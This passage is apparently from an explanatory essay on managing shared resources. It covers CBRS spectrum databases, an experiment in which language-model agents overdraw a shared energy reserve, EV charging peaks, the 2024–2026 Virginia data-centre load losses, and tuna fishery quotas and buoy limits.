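The United States shares one band through central control instead. The Citizens Broadband Radio Service, or CBRS, covers 3,550 to 3,700 MHz and has three tiers of users. Incumbents, chiefly Navy radars, come first. Companies that bought priority licences at auction, each for 10 MHz in one county, come second. Anyone else with approved equipment may use what remains for free.

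A CBRS radio needs permission to transmit. It registers its location and other details with a Spectrum Access System, an automated database that a private company runs with government approval. The database calculates whether the radio would interfere with users in a higher tier, then grants it a frequency and a power limit. The radio has to keep checking in. When sensors on the coast detect a radar, the databases take minutes to move nearby radios to other frequencies or withdraw their permission. Other changes are slower. Shea puts the normal timescale of CBRS at a day, compared with seconds in DARPA's contest.

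This gives the steward a register of users, a way to check them, and the power to cut one off, all of which a Wi-Fi network lacks. This arrangement is better suited to protecting radars than to dividing the remaining spectrum. The rules don't protect free users from one another, so the lowest tier is still a commons.

Use of CBRS has grown quickly, according to figures from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's spectrum. In *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*, Boulware and Romaniello counted 400,403 active devices in July 2024, about three times as many as in April 2021. NTIA's *Summary and Acknowledgements* adds that 82.7% of US counties had at least one active device, up from 56.4%. More of the new devices were in counties where radar protection can interrupt service than in other counties. The risk of interruption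 evidently did not keep users away, though many of these counties are on the coast, where a lot of people live.

NCTA (2023), the cable industry's association, argued from an earlier edition of these data that sharing supports commercial use while protecting incumbents. The figures support the claim about commercial use much better than the claim about protection, because they count devices and permissions, not interference. They cannot show how often radars received interference or how badly free users crowd one another.

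The free tier matters most in the current dispute. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that 96.3% of CBRS radios were using it in July 2026. New America, a think tank, got the figure by analyzing one database operator's records. BMW, for example, uses the band for a private network at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Supporters of the present system fear that the government will allow higher power levels or auction the band.

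Higher power would let each transmitter cover a wider area, so an operator would need fewer of them, but it would also spread interference farther. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so ten times the power carries the same level of interference about three times as far, over ten times the area. Buildings and hills reduce the effect, but a factory's low-power network could still lose channels to a transmitter well outside its grounds.

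An auction would sell the band to owners who bear the losses from any congestion they cause, as the sole owner of Gordon's fishery did. These owners could promise their customers more reliable service. But a factory that needs coverage only within its own walls may be unable to outbid a national phone company, even if its use would interfere with nobody. The 96.3% figure measures how many radios a change could disrupt, but not how much traffic they carry or what that traffic is worth.

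NTIA has also described a less drastic change, in which incumbents would announce when and where they need the band. The databases could then rely less on sensors to detect radar, though the military would have to trust them with its plans. NTIA presents the change as a step towards sharing in which "everyone informs", and cites DARPA's contest as a foundation.

### Learning radios and language models

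More recent research has returned to radios that decide for themselves. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) tested radars that share a band without communicating, using both recorded and simulated signals. Several learned by trial and error, while one followed a fixed rule of finding the occupied frequencies and avoiding them. When each radar worked alone, the fixed rule earned the highest average score in every environment. That doesn't guarantee the rule would work well for a group, because several radars following it might detect the same gap and move into it together, as the users in the congestion game did.

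Other proposals use language models. *BLAST* (2026) proposes AI agents that trade spectrum over a blockchain, and *LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access* (2026) uses a language model to manage access for large numbers of users. *Embodied Intelligent Spectrum Management* (2026) proposes that robots and self-driving cars sense the airwaves, reason about what users need and coordinate their access. According to that paper, spectrum management still relies mainly on fixed allocations and rules that experts set in advance. These are all research designs, whereas Wi-Fi's random waits and the CBRS databases already manage real traffic with much simpler programs.

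Speed also limits what a language model could do here. If a model takes one second to answer, about 110,000 Wi-Fi slots go by. The model could plausibly rent a channel for an hour or plan a factory's network, but simpler software would still have to decide when to send each packet.

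## Electricity: a drained energy reserve and devices that switch on together

Electricity allows slower decisions than radio does. A household that stores energy by day and uses it at night makes only a few choices every 24 hours, which a language model can easily handle. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether language model agents would leave enough energy for later by having four copies of one model share a reserve.

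Each copy runs one household for 24 rounds, each with a day and a night. By day, the household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity, which it can store in its own battery or put into the reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, though it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that. It uses its own battery first and then asks the reserve for the rest. If the four households together ask for more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request and buys the shortfall from the grid at a high price.

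The reserve can hold 60 kWh. It refills each day along the logistic curve and starts half full, the level at which it refills fastest. Heavy use gradually reduces its capacity.

The prompt instructed each copy to keep its own household supplied throughout the run. It warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, but it did not tell the copies to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The copies could not communicate or see each other's choices. They were given the current level of the reserve and the size of the next refill, but not the number of rounds or the level at which the reserve refills fastest.

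### When demand exceeds regrowth

A household that stores all its spare electricity is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four households together need 11 kWh from the reserve. The researchers divided this demand by the maximum sustainable yield, and varied the ratio by changing only how fast the reserve refills. At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can regain up to 13.75 kWh a day, more than the households need. That maximum falls to 11 kWh at a ratio of 1.0, 10 kWh at 1.1, and about 9.2 kWh at 1.2.

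Above 1.0, the households cannot use all the electricity they want indefinitely, but they only need to cut back a little. At 1.2, they have to save about 1.8 kWh a night in total, which is a little under 0.5 kWh each, out of the 3 kWh that each can switch off.

To measure overuse, the researchers calculated a "reserve gap", the fraction by which the reserve falls short of half its current capacity at the end of a night. If half of capacity is 30 kWh and the reserve holds 18 kWh, the gap is 0.4. If the reserve is at or above half of capacity, the gap is zero. The gap for a run is the average over all 24 nights.

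They tested three models in six conditions, with ten runs of each combination, or 180 runs in all. The table gives the average gaps.

| Model | Ratio 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, fast regrowth | 1.2, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

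Up to a ratio of 1.0, the models drew almost nothing from the lower half of the reserve. At 1.1, all three models overused it, and each model's smallest gap was larger than its largest gap at 1.0. At 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs with ordinary regrowth and little reasoning practically emptied the reserve.

The fast-regrowth check tested whether the reserve's slow recovery caused the gaps. The reserve refilled almost as quickly as in the 0.8 condition, but the households needed 16.2 kWh a night, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The gaps grew, so slow regrowth was not the cause. The increase is unsurprising, because the nightly excess rose from 1.8 to 2.7 kWh while the reserve still started at 30 kWh.

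More reasoning clearly helped only Gemini, and even its reserve eventually fell below half of capacity. GPT's gap rose, but chance could explain the increase, and Grok's barely changed.

Grok's results almost exactly match those expected from households that never hold back. Such households store all their spare electricity, switch nothing off and request whatever they still need from the reserve. At a ratio of 1.2, their reserve would, by calculation, fall below half of capacity in round 5 and run out in round 14, with a gap of about 0.58. Grok's average gap was 0.576, and its reserve ran out, on average, shortly after round 14. GPT's copies requested about 6% less than such households would in the first twelve rounds, and their reserve lasted until about round 20.

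Grok's households did economise in the end. Once the reserve is empty, it doesn't regrow, and the four households are together 11 kWh short every night, six times the saving that would have kept it going. The shortfall over the last ten nights is about 110 kWh. Grok's households bought only 28 kWh from the grid in an average run, so they must have covered most of the rest by switching devices off.

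### Short-sighted or trapped?

Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture although each acts sensibly for himself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks for the same reserve to find out whether the households faced the same problem. Both benchmarks treat a kWh bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and a kWh switched off as a loss of one half. They also use a discount factor, the weight that each round gets relative to the one before it. A future loss counts half as much as a loss now when it is about 14 rounds away with a factor of 0.95, or about seven rounds away with a factor of 0.90.

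In one benchmark, a planner picks a single policy for all four households to minimise their combined losses. The planner keeps the reserve at or above half of capacity at all four ratios, even with a factor of 0.90. In the other benchmark, each household minimises only its own losses, given what the others do. The calculation searches for a combination of policies in which no household could reduce its losses much by changing its own policy.

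| Discount factor | Self-interested users' gap at 1.1 | Gap at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Self-interested households that care enough about later rounds therefore keep the reserve too, because each will need it again. The models had the same reason to hold back, since they were instructed to keep the supply going for the whole run. When they drained the reserve, they harmed the group and also failed at their own task. This points to short-sightedness more than to a dilemma that no self-interested user could escape.

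The models' gaps match those of households with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92, and the researchers describe the models as behaving like "impatient optimisers". But a model that covered each night's needs without considering later rounds would look the same, because at a factor of 0.90 and a ratio of 1.2, the benchmark reserve runs out in round 14, just as it does when nobody holds back. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that poor planning, a misunderstanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each explain the pattern.

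Mistrust could also explain it. The calculation gives one stable outcome at 0.95, but there may be others in which everyone drains the reserve because they expect everyone else to. The copies could not see what the others took, so they had little reason to trust each other. People in Ostrom's laboratory also overharvested when they could not communicate, so the experiment with the copies gives no reason to think that models manage shared resources worse than people do.

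The experiment also differs from any real energy system because its reserve gains extra energy when it is half full, as a fish stock does, and a real battery does not. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, cheap versions of larger models, and Gemini's improvement with more reasoning suggests that stronger models might do better. The copies had no rules, penalties or means of talking, so the results describe open access and do not test those remedies.

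### How a low price creates a new peak

A real grid is mostly a congestion resource, although frequent overloads age its transformers, the devices that lower the voltage for groups of homes. Whether the grid has enough capacity depends largely on when power is used, and automatic devices can strain it by switching on at the same time.

Suppose 100 homes share a transformer. Their load peaks at 143 kilowatts (kW) on winter evenings and falls to 50 kW by midnight. Fifty of the homes have an electric car that needs half an hour of charging at 11 kW. The electricity supplier lowers the price at midnight to draw demand away from the evening. If every car starts charging then, the load jumps to 600 kW, more than four times the evening peak. Nine cars would be enough to exceed that peak. If the charging were spread evenly over six hours, all fifty cars would add only 46 kW.

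The evening peak and the charging power in this example come from *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), which reviews 44 studies of electric cars whose charging follows prices. Almost all of the studies found a new peak, and in most of them the peak at least doubled. Only six used field experiments or meter data, but five of those also found a new peak.

Utilities had seen this problem years earlier. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) describes trials in which a "timer peak" occurred because many owners had set their cars to start charging as soon as the cheap period began. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) summarises a more recent Dutch field study in which charging moved to after 2 a.m. For groups of ten households, the new overloads outweighed the relief during the expensive hours.

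In a simulation of Bern, *Prosumer Synchronisation Risk* (2026) found that time-varying tariffs flattened the load when 30% or 70% of customers had them, but when every customer had a tariff with a fixed cheap period, a new peak formed as that period began. A trial with a few hundred volunteers could therefore overstate how well a tariff would work across a whole city.

Hirth thinks most simulations exaggerate the problem, because 34 of the 38 he reviewed treat prices as fixed. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they push up the wholesale price in that hour. Suppose electricity costs 4, 5 and 6 cents at 1, 2 and 3 a.m., and every million cars charging in the same hour add 1 cent to that hour's price. If prices stayed fixed, six million cars would all charge at 1 a.m. If prices rise with demand, three million charge at 1 a.m., two million at 2 a.m. and one million at 3 a.m. The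 price is then 7 cents in all three hours, so no owner can save money by switching to another hour.

Hirth simulated 100 German homes, half of which had electric cars that charged according to the wholesale price. The local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices, beyond the growth in consumption from the cars, and by 5% with the feedback.

This result assumes that suppliers predict their customers' response correctly when they buy electricity, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they do not yet do so. If cars reacted to last night's prices instead, they would all switch from charging at 1 a.m. to 2 a.m. together, like the ten users in the congestion game who adjusted at once. The simulation also assumes that electric cars are spread evenly across the country, but Hirth found that new peaks return where cars cluster, because demand in one crowded neighbourhood hardly affects a national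 price. A tariff whose cheap period always starts at midnight does not adjust to demand from one night to the next, so the jump to 600 kW would remain.

### Random delays for car chargers

The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* use random delays, as Wi-Fi does. Since 30 June 2022, charge points sold in Great Britain for home or workplace use have had to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their power. They must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds and to accept a new maximum delay over a network.

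The owner can cancel the delay each time. It doesn't apply if another system has already added an equivalent delay, or while the charge point is providing certain balancing services to the grid.

The same regulations require preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8–11 a.m. and 4–10 p.m., though owners can change them. Without a delay, the preset hours could create a new problem, because many charge points might start at exactly 10 p.m.

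The delay helps the national grid most. If 100,000 chargers of 11 kW start together, they add 1,100 megawatts (MW) at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, they add about 110 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond.

It does much less for a single transformer. In the example of the 100 homes, all fifty cars would have started by ten past midnight and none would finish before half past, so the load would still reach 600 kW. Even a maximum delay of 30 minutes would mainly shorten the peak. To keep the load below the evening peak, the supplier could divide the cars into seven groups whose cheap periods start half an hour apart. At most eight cars would then charge at a time, for a total load of 138 kW.

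Random delays are also easier to sustain here than on Wi-Fi. A Wi-Fi device that shortens its waits gets a larger share of the channel, while a car owner saves no money by starting to charge at midnight instead of ten minutes later. Owners can legally cancel the delay, but most have little reason to.

### The Virginia data centres

A sudden drop in load can also strain a grid, because generation has to match consumption from second to second. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review* reconstructs what followed. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's grids.)

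Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried three times to put it back into service. This caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the voltage in the area to 25–40% of normal.

Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or other backup power, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and with a typical setting, three within a minute make the data centre stay on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centres.

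No single site was large enough to cause this. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each. Most of the load disconnected at the same moment because many owners' equipment followed much the same rule.

The grid coped well this time. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and its voltage rose to 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off some equipment. However, grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of large users.

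Simple automation made the decision to disconnect. AI agents played no part in it, whatever the computers inside were running. The problem resembles GitHub's trouble with retries, because the line's equipment kept trying to reconnect and the data centres' controls counted each failed attempt as a new fault. Those controls worked like a circuit breaker that never resets itself. NERC advised grid companies to allow for this when they set up automatic reconnection. If the attempts had come 40 seconds apart, for example, no minute would have contained three dips.

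The data centres caused trouble by disconnecting from the grid, not by overusing it in the ordinary sense. The incentives are still those of a commons, because each owner made its own computers safer while everyone connected to the grid shared the risk.

About 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid in the same area again on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another line, the load on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and several other states, fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest load transfer PJM has experienced.

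According to PJM, the data centres disconnected from the grid in two waves. The line's failure triggered the first, of 2,970 MW. That loss of load disturbed the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The second wave is more worrying because those sites were reacting to the disconnection of other data centres, not to the original fault. PJM restored the balance between generation and load within nine minutes.

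### New rules for large loads

Six days before the July event, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the US energy regulator FERC, required NERC to file its first mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines, by 31 December 2026. NERC also had to propose a way of registering the companies responsible for these loads, and to send FERC a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. At the time, these companies were not on NERC's register and its standards did not apply to them.

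NERC (2026) opened draft standards for comment until 18 September. They covered studies before a site connects, the data it must share while operating, and how its protective equipment coordinates with the grid's. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100,000 volts or above. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

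These first standards do not include ride-through requirements, which set how deep or long a dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC had decided to settle procedures first and leave out technical details that were still changing. PJM did not expect NERC's ride-through requirements until 2027.

On 16 November, PJM (2026) therefore asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements for computational loads of 50 MW or more, starting on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have a year to comply. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centres had followed them. It already serves about 10,000 MW of such loads and expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030.

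Texas has gone further on this point. Its grid operator, ERCOT, has ride-through requirements and demands detailed computer models to check that sites can meet them, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

The 50 MW threshold could leave some data centres uncovered. In the 2024 event, the average connection lost about 25 MW, while the average substation lost 50 to 60 MW. The number of those data centres that the new rules would cover may depend on whether a site with several connections counts as one load or several.

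Ride-through also does not solve the problem of data centres reconnecting after they have left the grid. If 1,500 MW came back at the same moment, the surge in demand would be like the one from cars that start charging at midnight, but much larger. In its review, NERC recommended that grid companies agree with large users on how fast those users may reconnect, and PJM plans to develop such limits later.

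## Fishing quotas and automated fish-finding

A fish stock takes much longer to recover than an electricity grid. A decade ago, overfishing had cut Pacific bluefin tuna to 2.6% of its historic population, and the stock has only recently recovered, according to *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree* (De Augustinis, 2026).

Stewards usually try to prevent such declines with a total allowable catch, the tonnage that all boats together may take in a year. Scientists estimate the size of the stock, and the steward sets a catch that the stock can sustain. In the logistic example, a stock of 30 regrows by 8.4 a year, so a catch of 6 would let it grow by 2.4.

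The catch limit has to change as the stock grows or shrinks. In September 2026, the countries that manage tuna in the eastern Pacific adopted a rule for bluefin that cuts catches automatically if the stock declines again. They failed to agree on a similar plan for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack.

### The race to fish

A limit on the total catch can protect the stock, but it gives every owner a reason to fish faster. Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes and each catches 10 tonnes a day. The season lasts ten days, and each boat lands 100 tonnes. If one owner buys a boat that catches 20 tonnes a day, the season ends after about nine days. That owner lands 182 tonnes and the others 91 each. If all ten owners buy such boats, the season lasts five days and each lands 100 tonnes again, but all of them have paid for a bigger boat.

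Individual quotas remove the reason to hurry. An owner with a 10% share of a 1,000-tonne limit can catch 100 tonnes at any time of year, and a faster boat doesn't increase the share. Shares that owners can sell or lease are known as individual transferable quotas. A share also becomes more valuable when the stock grows and the steward raises the total limit. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) argues that this gives owners a reason to look after the stock, whereas fishers without secure shares tend to lobby for ever larger limits.

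### Do tradable quotas prevent collapse?

Costello, Gaines and Lynham compared 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had adopted tradable quotas by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch so far. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, but the rate among fisheries with tradable quotas was about half that of the others.

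Most of the quota fisheries were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which might have had healthier fisheries anyway, so the researchers also compared them with similar fisheries in the same ecosystems or with related species. Among fisheries without quotas, the share that had collapsed rose by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under quotas offset roughly that increase. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

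Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, doubt that this comparison established cause and effect. Governments may introduce quotas because a fishery is doing well and there are profits to share out, or because it is in crisis. The 2008 study reported that the two groups were on similar paths before quotas, but Isaksen and Richter found that their paths already differed. The earlier study also could not separate the effect of tradable shares from that of a total limit.

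Their own analysis covered a wider range of quota systems. To isolate the effect of quotas, they used the fact that some governments also introduce quotas for forests, water or pollution, which suggests that these governments generally prefer such systems and are not reacting to the state of the fish. They still found that quotas lowered the probability of collapse by 7–8% on average. The benefit took about ten years to appear, then grew to about 11% after 20 years and 21% after 26. Tradable quotas worked better than non-tradable ones.

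The evidence on how quotas affect the size of fish stocks is weaker. Catches are a poor guide to stock size because they fall under a strict limit as well as when a stock shrinks. Isaksen and Richter had direct estimates of biomass, the total weight of living fish, for only a few stocks, and their results for these were too uncertain to show an effect. They also cite several earlier studies that found little or no average change in biomass. Costello and Corbett Grainger later found that quotas helped overexploited stocks but made no difference to healthy ones. This could explain the earlier findings, because it would make collapses rarer without changing average biomass much.

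Quotas therefore probably reduce collapses, but slowly and not everywhere. They seem to work best where the law protects ownership well and the fish breed fast, and Isaksen and Richter found that few fisheries have both advantages.

### Discards, leases and large owners

Quotas can also encourage waste. Suppose an owner has one tonne of quota left and has just caught a tonne of small fish worth $1,000. A tonne of large fish would sell for $3,000 and cost $500 to catch. If the limit counts only fish brought ashore, the owner earns $1,500 more by throwing the small fish back and fishing again. If the discarded fish die, the stock loses two tonnes, but the steward records only one.

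Some fishery managers forbid crews from discarding fish. In the eastern Pacific, purse seiners, which draw a net around a whole school of fish, must keep and land nearly all the tropical tuna they catch, according to the Federal Register (2025). But crews can break such a rule undetected unless someone monitors them.

Trading also tends to concentrate quotas among fewer owners. Many people object to this, though Ostrom thought fewer owners might find it easier to cooperate. Crews may then have to lease quota from absentee owners, which weakens their stake in the future of the stock. Quota holders might report cheating by others because cheating lowers the value of their shares, or they might come to care only about the money. Isaksen and Richter discuss these possibilities but do not measure them separately.

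### Buoys that look for tuna

Tuna gather under floating objects such as logs. Since the early 1990s, purse seiner crews have increasingly put out their own rafts, called drifting fish aggregating devices, with tracking buoys attached. A crew can now follow a device by satellite from almost anywhere and sail straight to it instead of searching. Most buoys also carry an echo-sounder, which sends out sound pulses and uses the echoes to estimate how much fish is below.

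Wain, Guéry and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the increase in fishing efficiency*, studied the French fleet in the Indian Ocean, which switched to echo-sounder buoys around 2012. When a ship fished at its own fish-aggregating device with an echo-sounder, it caught 2 to 2.5 tonnes more each time it set its net, or about 10% more. The chance of a failed set did not change. Small catches became less common and large ones more common, which suggests that crews used the buoys to choose the fullest devices. The 10% does not include any time they saved by skipping the others.

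Crews can also use models that predict where fish are likely to be. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, describes rapid growth in public data on ocean temperature, colour and currents. Catches of swordfish and some tuna, for example, are higher near certain temperature fronts, so forecasting the fronts helps crews find the fish.

Better equipment of all kinds makes fleets more efficient each year. Eigaard and colleagues (2014), in *Technological development in fisheries management*, put average growth at 3.2% a year. Hoyle also cites a review by Palomares and Pauly of 51 estimates, most of them between 2% and 4%. Shorter studies tend to give higher figures, with about 4% a year expected from a ten-year study and 1.3% from a century-long one. Researchers may prefer to study new devices with large effects, which would make the estimates from short studies too high.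 Long studies often miss gradual improvements, which would make their estimates too low.

### Why a limit on days loosens

In Gordon's model, the catch is cEP, where E is the fishing effort, c is the efficiency of each unit of effort, and P is the fish population. A limit on days at sea caps E, but c can still grow.

Suppose a steward allows 100 days of fishing a year in the logistic example. At first this takes 20% of the stock, or 10 out of 50, which equals regrowth. Fishing efficiency then grows by 3.2% a year.

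| Year | Share of stock taken in 100 days | Stock under the day limit | Catch under the day limit | Days needed under a catch limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 27% | 41 | 11.2 | 73 |
| 20 | 38% | 24 | 9.1 | 53 |
| 30 | 51% | 8 | 4.3 | 39 |

Better technology lets the fleet fish out the stock under the day limit, but under the catch limit the stock stays at 50 and the fleet needs fewer days to catch the same amount. The steward could keep the day limit equally strict by cutting it by about 3% every year, but would need to know how fast efficiency was growing. Seasonal closures have the same weakness. The purse seine fishery in the eastern Pacific closes for 72 days a year, and if efficiency grew by 3.2% a year, a fleet would make up for the lost days in about seven years.

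One weakness of a catch limit is that it doesn't fall automatically when the stock does. If a bad year reduces the stock to 45, a fleet that takes 20% of it catches 9 and the stock recovers, while a fixed catch of 10 keeps shrinking it. The steward has to notice the decline and lower the limit.

Technology can hide that decline. Many stock estimates rely on the catch per unit of fishing, and in year 10 of the example the catch per day is 12% higher than at the start, although the stock is 18% smaller. Hoyle warns that ignoring growth in fishing power usually makes estimates too optimistic, and that zero growth is rarely plausible. For western Pacific longliners, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, Hoyle estimates that replacing vessels alone increases fishing power by about 0.5% to 2.2% a year.

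The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's 2024 yellowfin assessment assumed that longliners' fishing efficiency either stayed the same or grew by 0.5% a year (IOTC, 2024). If an assessment assumed 0.5% but efficiency really grew by 1% a year for 30 years, catch rates alone would overstate the stock's size relative to the start of that period by 16%. The Commission's assessment also used other data, such as data from tagged fish, which may have reduced the error.

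### Selling days in the western Pacific

The largest test of a day limit is in the western and central Pacific. Ligaiula reports that boats there caught a record 3.059 million tonnes of tuna in 2024. A group of island countries, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, sets a yearly limit on fishing days for purse seiners. The countries divide the days among themselves and sell them to fishing companies.

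*Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026) reports no clear rise in catch per set or per day since the scheme began in 2007–08, although by the arithmetic above each day should have become more productive. Catch per set at floating objects rose from 1990 to about 2007, while drifting devices with tracking buoys spread through the fleet. The largest gain may therefore have come before the limit took effect.

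The latest assessment shows that the stock of skipjack, the main species in the catch, has been fairly stable since about 2010, so a falling stock is unlikely to have hidden further gains in efficiency. Hamer and Teears suggest that echo-sounders may be less accurate than expected, and that access fees make it expensive to follow a device from one country's waters into another's. Efficiency growth is therefore not inevitable, though a new technology could start it again.

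### What tracking shows and what it misses

Researchers have already used satellite tracking to correct this fishery's records. A day spent searching for tuna counts as a fishing day, but a day in transit does not. Since about 2010, crews have increasingly written "transit" in their logbooks when they were probably searching. Hamer and Teears therefore estimated fishing days from the ships' positions and speeds, which authorities have tracked since 2008, and their totals were closer to the scheme's own records. Undercounting fishing days would also have made each day look more productive than it was. Companies pay for fishing days, so they have a motive to report fewer, but the comparison cannot distinguish cheating from careless record-keeping.

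Public tracking through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) is patchier. Ships use AIS to broadcast their positions for safety, and satellites can also pick up the signals. Hoyle cites an estimate that 71% of large fishing vessels used it in 2014, though some switch it off or send false positions. Most purse seiners in the Indian Ocean probably switch it off away from port because of pirates, so a ship that isn't broadcasting may have an innocent reason. AIS also helps crews find fish by showing them where their competitors are.

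A ship's position doesn't show what the crew throws back. Onboard cameras can record the catch as it comes in, and reviewers can compare a sample of the footage with the logbook. Cameras would be most useful against discards like those in the quota example, but each one records only the part of the deck it faces, and people have to watch the footage or check the software that reviews it. Atlantic tuna-fishing countries were still discussing electronic monitoring in 2026, according to Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF's *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026). In the western Pacific, Ligaiula reports, human observers cover longliners and purse seiners unequally, and the regional commission says such gaps hinder its work.

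### Disputes over buoys

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) limited each ship to 300 operating buoys at a time (IOTC, 2023). In 2024 its members agreed to lower the limit to 250 in 2026 and 225 in 2028, according to Global Seafood Alliance's *IOTC resolution immediately bans use of fully non-biodegradable drifting fish aggregating devices*. One reason is that fish aggregating devices attract young bigeye and yellowfin tuna. According to the IOTC resolution, ships had used more of these devices to keep up their catches and had caught many more young tuna as a result.

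Like a day limit, a buoy limit restricts catches less as the equipment improves. If catches were proportional to the number of buoys, another 10% increase in catch per buoy would cancel half the effect of cutting the limit from 300 buoys to 250.

An earlier attempt to go further failed. In February 2023 the commission adopted a yearly 72-day ban on fishing at drifting devices. BLOOM and Blue Marine Foundation (2026), two campaign groups fighting the European Union's objection in court, report that 11 members objected, including Kenya, which had sponsored the proposal. These objections annulled the ban before it took effect. In July 2025 an EU court told the European Commission to reconsider its objection, but the Commission appealed, and the case was still open in May 2026.

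The lower buoy limits came from an EU proposal in 2024. Indonesia, Pakistan, Somalia and South Africa had proposed stricter limits and a closure in *On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (DFADs)* (2024). French tuna producers nevertheless called the new rules unfair to European fleets, partly because some other members got easier terms, according to SeafoodSource's *IOTC adopts rules for FADs, but Indian Ocean yellowfin still facing overfishing*.

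Catch limits lead to similar disputes. Saving Seafood reports that in May 2026 the commission became the first tuna body to divide the catch of all three tropical species among its members. Somalia had objected to the yellowfin limits by 30 July, according to a circular from IOTC (2026). The members make their own rules, in line with Ostrom's third principle, but a member that objects in time can exempt itself from them.

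Countries that stay in face a mild penalty for exceeding their limits. Under the bigeye rules that IOTC (2026) summarises, a country that exceeds its limit over three years loses 110% of the excess from its next allowance. A country that overfishes by 1,000 tonnes therefore gives up 1,100 tonnes about three years later, only 100 tonnes more than the excess it caught.

The commission has also set up an online register of buoys, due to open on 1 July 2026. In June, a working group found that the register accepted buoy numbers in any format, which could make it impossible to match a buoy with its earlier record (IOTC, 2026). Members also disagreed about how to treat exchanges of buoys between ships, which matters because several ships can share data from the same buoys. If ten ships with 250 buoys each pooled their data, every crew could choose among 2,500 buoys without any ship exceeding its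 limit.

The western Pacific's fisheries commission may be next to tighten its rules. It was reviewing controls on drifting devices in early December, according to PINA's *WCPFC reviews tighter controls on drifting fish aggregating devices* (2026).

### If an agent chose where to fish

The buoys and models in these fisheries are simple automation that informs a human skipper. We can only infer what would happen if AI agents chose the fishing grounds or traded quota.

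An agent that planned a route past the fullest devices would increase the catch per day. If such agents raised efficiency by 10% a year instead of 3.2%, the share of the stock that ships could catch in 100 days of fishing would double in about seven years instead of 22. Ships that relied on the same forecast might converge on the same school, which would waste fuel and offset part of the gain.

With individual catch quotas, an agent could raise profits mainly by saving fuel or choosing more valuable fish. But if its operator told it to maximise the value of each tonne landed, it would have the same reason as a human owner to discard small fish. Automated quota trading could help reduce another kind of discarding, because a ship that accidentally caught a species it had no quota for could lease quota before reaching port. Such trading would not correct a total catch limit that was too high.

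Agents could also make stock estimates less reliable, because fishery managers would see larger catches without knowing how much the search had improved. Requiring operators to hand over the agents' logs could fill that gap, because the logs would record where each ship searched and found nothing, as well as where it fished.

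## Language models running a simulated fishery

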